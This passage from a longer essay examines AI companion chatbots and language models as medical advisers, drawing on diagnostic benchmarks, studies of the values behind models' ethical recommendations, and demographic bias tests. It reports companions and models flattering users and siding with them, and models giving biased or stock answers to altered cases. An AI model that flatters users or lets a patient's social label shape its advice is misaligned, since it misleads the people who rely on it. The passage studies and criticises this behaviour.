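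A reminder would be more useful if it addressed what the user is about to rely on. Before Owen acts on Nell's opinion of the funeral, the app could ask him to describe the quarrel again as his brother would. If Nell then sided with the brother, Owen would see that its approval had depended on who was telling the story. Researchers use the same kind of contrast case to test for moral competence, and here it would weaken the specific attribution of competence that could mislead Owen. None of the studies discussed here tested such a reminder.

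Limits on claims to feel or care would reduce guilt more directly. If companions could not write that the user's absence hurt or frightened them, users would have less reason to come home early. But a companion can seem caring without claiming to be. Nell could ask about Owen's knee every night without ever using the word "care", and if Safronov is right, that steady attention would be enough to create the impression.

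Making companions colder could also backfire. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who talked to the expressive voice were less emotionally dependent than those who used text, once the researchers adjusted for time spent. Among heavy users, those who talked to the neutral voice had less contact with other people and more compulsive use than those who used text. The expressive voice's advantage shrank with longer use, so the trial doesn't support making companions as warm as possible. But it suggests that a companion's human-like manner is a poor predictor of how much harm it will do.

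Reducing flattery would address the harm best supported by experiments, but it might strengthen the attribution of moral competence. Owen could think more highly of a companion that sometimes told him he was wrong, because it would seem to have a mind of its own. That would matter less if the companion's criticism was usually sound. A companion that took users' side against everyone else would probably do more damage to their relationships, even if they correctly regarded it as a program.

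Companies could also make the end of a relationship with a companion easier for users. Knox and colleagues mention that some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left without dying, which spared their owners the distress of a death. A companion that left in a similar way could ease the ending without correcting what the user attributes to it. Notice before a major change would help users whatever they believed about their companion, since the Replika developers' decision hurt people partly because it came without warning.

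Commercial incentives work against several of these measures. Users in the flattery experiments preferred the model that made them less willing to apologise, and a company that trains its models on users' ratings may unintentionally reinforce that preference. These incentives are the best argument for companion-chatbot laws such as California's SB 243, because a legal requirement binds a company's competitors too. But a law that required only a notice saying "this is not a person" would leave most of Owen's beliefs unchanged and would not help his brother. To deal with flattery, a regulator could repeat the forum test on every new version of a companion, using posts the model had not seen, and publish how often it sided with someone most readers thought was in the wrong.

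## Language models as medical advisers

A patient who asks a language model about her treatment usually can't check the medical part of the answer, whereas someone whose AI companion sides with him against his brother can at least compare the reply with what he knows of his brother. The patient also may not notice that part of the answer is moral rather than medical. Diagnosing her and predicting what each treatment would do takes clinical skill, but deciding which treatment is worth having also takes moral judgment. A model with a great deal of clinical skill could therefore still lack moral competence.

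### What a diagnostic score measures

On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a study of Microsoft's MAI-DxO system. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient, order tests and revise their theories as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

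The cases were simulations, and the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would probably bring in specialists for such puzzling cases. Still, the gap is very large, and an earlier study had similar results. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes experiments in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on the records of real emergency patients.

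A diagnostic score counts how often a system names the expected disease. Suppose an 88-year-old man is losing weight because of a lymphoma. A system that diagnoses the lymphoma gets full marks even if he never agreed to the biopsy, nobody told him plainly what the result meant, or the system would have ordered fewer tests for a poorer man. The correct diagnosis also doesn't settle whether he should have chemotherapy, since he and his daughter could read the same biopsy report and disagree.

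Even the design of a diagnostic system involves a choice about values. Microsoft tested a cheaper version that scored 81 per cent on the hard cases at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems. It scored two percentage points lower than the more expensive version, which amounts to about six more missed diagnoses over 304 cases. Measuring this trade-off doesn't determine whether the savings are worth the additional missed diagnoses.

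### A patient who asks whether to stop

Irene is 71 and has incurable cancer. With chemotherapy she will probably live about ten months, but she will spend one week in every three in bed, too sick to read. Without it she will probably live about six months, most of them fairly comfortable. She asks a language model whether she should stop the chemotherapy.

To see what the answer depends on, count a good month as 1 and let *q* be the value to Irene of a month in bed. Continuing treatment is then worth

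10 × (2/3 + *q*/3) ≈ 6.7 + 3.3*q*,

and stopping is worth 6. The two are equal when *q* is −0.2. If Irene thinks a week in bed is worth nothing but does her no harm, she should narrowly prefer to continue. If she finds those weeks a good deal worse than not being alive, she should stop. An oncologist can supply the ten, the six and the one week in three, but only Irene can supply *q*.

Adding up months also leaves out things Irene may care about more. Her granddaughter is getting married in eight months, and Irene might accept almost any number of bad weeks to be there. Or she might dread having her husband nurse her, though he might want to.

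The table sorts some statements that the model could make to Irene by what they depend on.

| Statement | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Chemotherapy would probably give you about four more months. | Medical fact |
| Another anti-sickness drug might shorten the bad weeks. | Medical fact |
| You would have a better chance of being at the wedding. | Medical fact, relevant because of what Irene values |
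| Four months are not worth so many weeks in bed. | Irene's values if she has said so, otherwise the model's weighting |
| Most people in your position choose comfort. | A fact about other people, which becomes the model's weighting if it decides the advice |
| You should stop. | The model's weighting, unless it follows from what Irene has said |

A model's weighting is the pattern of trade-offs in its recommendations, which it can have without caring about anything. The weighting can also influence statements that look purely factual. "Only four more months" and "two thirds more time" describe the same forecast, but Irene may well feel differently about treatment depending on which she reads.

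### The values behind models' recommendations

Researchers have written more about bias in medical models than about such choices. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* covers 27 papers. Seven of them mainly concern bias and fairness, and one concerns autonomy.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tried to measure the weighting directly. They used a language model to draft clinical dilemmas, had physicians review 110 of them, and kept 50. Each offers two medically reasonable options that favour different values. In one, a doctor can hold a psychiatric patient against his will to protect him from harm, or respect his wishes and discharge him. Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each case once.

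Every option has a label for each of four values: autonomy, beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The label is +1 if the option promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 otherwise. Let Δ be the difference between the two options' labels for a value, and let *p* be the proportion of answers that chose the first option. The researchers then found the weights *w* that best fitted

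log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*ₐΔₐ + *w*ᵦΔᵦ + *w*ₙΔₙ + *w*ⱼΔⱼ,

with one term for each of the four values, and converted the weights into shares that add up to 100 per cent.

Autonomy's share was 44 per cent for the physicians as a group, but between 6 and 13 per cent for GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro. The shares for the other eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were within the range of individual physicians.

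These shares need some caution because the conversion exaggerates modest differences in the weights. If autonomy had a weight of 0.4 and the other values had weights of zero, a one-step advantage in autonomy would raise the odds of a recommendation by about half, but autonomy's share would be about 61 per cent. The labels are also debatable. When other physicians relabelled the cases, they agreed with each other only 59 per cent of the time, and only six of the twelve models kept the same top value under the new labels. The models' order by distance from the physicians changed much less, so it is safer to conclude that some models differ from these physicians than to rank any one model's values.

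Another of the study's results doesn't depend on the labels. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of the physicians chose the same option. Yet the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of cases, and its answers varied no more when the physicians were divided. Suppose physicians split 55 to 45 over whether someone like Irene should stop. Two randomly chosen physicians will disagree about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495), so a second opinion has a good chance of showing her that the question is open. If she asks the same model again, she will probably get the same recommendation.

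A physician who answered the same question ten times would probably repeat herself too, and Chandak and colleagues compare most of the models to a single opinionated doctor. But a popular model could give the same contestable advice to everyone who asks, and that could be many more people than one doctor can see.

The models' written explanations make this harder to notice. Before making a recommendation, they mentioned on average 86 per cent of the values at stake, counting both sides equally. Irene could read a careful discussion of both options and conclude that the model had weighed them specifically for her, even though it would have reached the same verdict nearly every time.

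A different model might advise her differently. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 new yes-or-no dilemmas. On average, any two models gave the same answer 79 per cent of the time. The researchers set no correct answers, so their results show how much the models vary but not which is right.

### A human test and some altered cases

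*Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* (2024) describes an early attempt to measure moral competence in medicine. In mid-2023, Rashid, Skelly and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Moral Competence Test, which was made for people. It presents two dilemmas, one about a doctor who performs euthanasia and one about workers who break the law. For each, the respondent rates six arguments for the action and six against, from −4 to +4. The six arguments on each side represent Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, one for each stage.

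The test's score, the C-index, is high when the ratings follow the quality of the arguments and low when they follow the respondent's own opinion. An opponent of euthanasia who still rates a principled argument for it highly will score well. Over 50 attempts each, GPT-3.5 averaged 19.3 and GPT-4 averaged 29.0. Scores from 10 to 29 count as medium. Both models rated arguments for euthanasia higher than arguments against it.

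People find this test hard because they have opinions and want to defend them. A model may not have that difficulty, but it could still score well by giving higher marks to arguments that mention universal principles, whether or not it understood them. UAB Reporter explains that researchers designed such tests to expose human biases and errors, while models have weaknesses of their own. For instance, some models gave opposite answers to the same moral question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply in their own words. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that the dilemmas may also have been in ChatGPT's training data. In addition, the test's designer meant it for comparing groups of people. We can therefore learn little from the scores about whether GPT-4 was morally competent in the roadmap's sense, and nothing about newer models.

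Altered cases are more revealing. In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) changed familiar puzzles and medical dilemmas and ran each question ten times on seven models. Mind Matters (2025) quotes their finding that models often gave the "expected" answer instead of adapting to the facts of the case. This is the facsimile problem in a medical setting. For example, in one standard dilemma, parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. If a tester rewrites the case so that the parents have agreed, a model that still recommends overriding their refusal has answered the standard case instead of the altered one.

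Chandak and colleagues ran a related check on three newer models. Rewording the ethically relevant sentences changed fewer than 9 per cent of decisions, compared with 3 per cent when the text stayed the same. Reversing the meaning of those sentences changed 23 per cent, so the models evidently responded to the reversals but usually kept their original recommendation. Some of the unchanged decisions may have been right, since one reversed consideration needn't outweigh everything else in a case. Finding out how many would require physicians to judge which reversals should change the recommendation.

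### Patients who differ only by a label

A patient's income or sexuality should rarely affect her treatment. In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether patients' social groups affected the recommendations of nine models. They used 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 descriptions of the patient's social group and the same medical details. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients as for others. They also recommended advanced scans significantly more often for high-income patients. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences.

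The models were probably responding to the label. Higher rates of depression in some groups might justify an extra question about mood, but they could hardly justify a sixfold difference between patients with identical symptoms, and they wouldn't explain why richer people would need more scans.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the exercise on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement on GPT-4o, with apparently worse results on several measures. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better or worse. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* also reports the problem in the Chinese model Qwen, which rated women's need for pain medication lower than men's.

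### One liver and two patients

Irene's values can settle much of her own case, but they would not help in May's example of deciding who gets a transplant. Suppose a hospital has one liver and two patients who want it. Paul will die within days without it and would probably live four more years with it. Meera can wait a few months and would probably live fifteen more years with a transplant.

Clinical skill matters here too. If Meera has an 80 per cent chance of getting another liver in time, giving this one to Paul produces 4 + 0.8 × 15 = 16 expected years of life, compared with 15 if Meera gets it. If her chance is only 60 per cent, giving it to Paul produces 13. A better forecast can therefore reverse the decision, but only for someone who aims to save as many years as possible. Someone who thinks the hospital should always rescue whoever is closest to death would choose Paul in both cases,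 and someone who thinks waiting time should count would want to know how long each had been on the list.

In *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, all but one of the models consistently did better than random guessing at real-life triage decisions. Beating random guessing is a low standard for a system that might decide whether a patient lives. The result also doesn't show what a model would do without an accepted rule to follow.

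For transplants, the safest arrangement is for a public body to choose the rule for ranking the waiting list openly and for the model to supply only the forecasts. Bias could still enter before patients join the list. If models recommend more scans for richer patients, poorer patients with the same disease may join later, and even a fair ranking rule wouldn't help them.

### When a value choice passes for expertise

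If the model tells Irene that chemotherapy would give her one more month, when the true figure is four, it has made an ordinary medical error. Her oncologist can correct the error from the trial results, and researchers can count how often the model makes it.

Suppose the model gets every figure right and advises Irene to stop, because its recommendations give little weight to extra time. She stops, and dies six months later as forecast. Her records contain no sign of an error, and the model could repeat the advice to thousands of patients without lowering its accuracy score. If the advice was a mistake, it was because it relied on somebody else's trade-off to settle how she would spend the end of her life.

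If Irene thinks of the model as a moral agent, she may take its recommendation as the judgment of a wise person who has considered her situation. A very high diagnostic score could encourage this, since people tend to infer good motives from intelligence. But she could also trust the recommendation too much if she thought of the model as an instrument. She knows that another doctor might disagree with her doctor's opinion, but a machine's recommendation can look like a blood test result. So even if she is convinced that the model isn't a moral agent, she still needs to know which part of its answer isn't a matter of fact.

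A model's confidence is a poor guide to how stable its answers are. In the study by Mitsuyama and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most confident model, with a median rating of 0.95 out of 1, but it changed its answer at least once in six of the 60 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least confident, at 0.75, and never changed an answer.

A clinician might also defer to the model, though there is some evidence against this for diagnosis. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better than physicians without one, and worse than the model alone. The physicians who had the model may have ignored good advice. A hospital could reasonably respond by pressing its doctors to follow the model more often, but they might then also follow it on Irene's question, where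 its diagnostic record gives them no reason to.

### How people use medical advice from models

Bean and colleagues ran a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read about a medical problem, imagined having it at home, and decided what might be wrong and whether to seek help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search.

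The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when the researchers gave them the full description. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The two groups performed about the same at choosing what to do next, and most participants in each chose wrongly.

Some of the failure came from people leaving out information. The first message was incomplete in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a type of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to get emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. People also didn't always use good advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, far more often than the participants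 did in their final answers. One participant explained a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

These models are old, and a system that asks questions, as MAI-DxO does, might draw out the missing symptoms. Microsoft plans to test that with real patients in Boston. But the study also gives reason to worry about values, because people who forget to mention a stiff neck may also forget to mention a wedding, especially if they think their question is purely medical.

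### The case for using them

Irene's oncologist may have only fifteen minutes for her. A language model can explain the side effects as often as she asks, at any hour, and she can ask it things that she would be embarrassed to ask a person. Many people have no oncologist, or wait months to see one. According to surveys that Bean and colleagues cite, one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month. For someone who would otherwise get no professional advice, it is fair to compare the chatbot with a search engine or a neighbour.

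Consistency can also be an advantage. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which physicians' beliefs about treatment predicted regional differences in American health spending better than patients' preferences did. If Irene's treatment already depends on which doctor she sees, human advice can also impose other people's values on her. A model that treated similar patients alike would make treatment depend less on chance, which would be a clear improvement if "similar" included what the patients wanted. A model that gives everyone the same answer regardless of what they want only replaces many doctors' preferences with a single set.

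### Safeguards

An adviser could ask Irene about her values before recommending anything, including what a good week looks like for her, what she would most regret missing, and how bad her worst weeks are. This would help when messages are incomplete, but it isn't enough. Four models gave autonomy little weight in the cases that Chandak and colleagues used, even though those cases already stated what the patient or the patient's representative wanted. Developers should therefore check that the answers affect the advice. They could give a model the same medical facts about two patients, one hoping to live long enough to attend a wedding and the other exhausted by treatment, and see whether it advises them differently. Chandak and colleagues note that current evidence suggests it is difficult to steer a model's values in this way.

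The model could also disclose the trade-off by telling Irene what would change its recommendation. Stopping makes sense if the bad weeks are worse to her than losing the time, and continuing makes sense if she wants above all to be at the wedding. She could then disagree with the advice without disputing the medicine. This would be more useful than a list of considerations on each side, which models already provide. Showing her several models' answers might reveal that the question is open, but models often agree with each other, and whoever picks the models also influences which values she hears.

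A named clinician should answer for advice that a hospital gives through a model. Mount Sinai quotes Soffer's view that human oversight must stay central, because small changes to familiar cases exposed the models' blind spots. If a model is not a fitting target of blame, naming a clinician also makes a responsibility gap less likely. But a doctor who approves forty recommendations an hour can do little more than sign them. To answer for Irene's recommendation, the clinician needs time to talk to her, the authority to overrule the model, and a record of what she said she wanted and how the model used it. The clinician also has to avoid simply substituting a personal view, since physicians disagree about these cases too.

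Someone who asks a public chatbot at home has no such clinician. A well-designed model would suggest that Irene take the forecast and the questions about her values to her next appointment. If she has no appointment, the model should explain what each choice would mean for her rather than tell her to stop.
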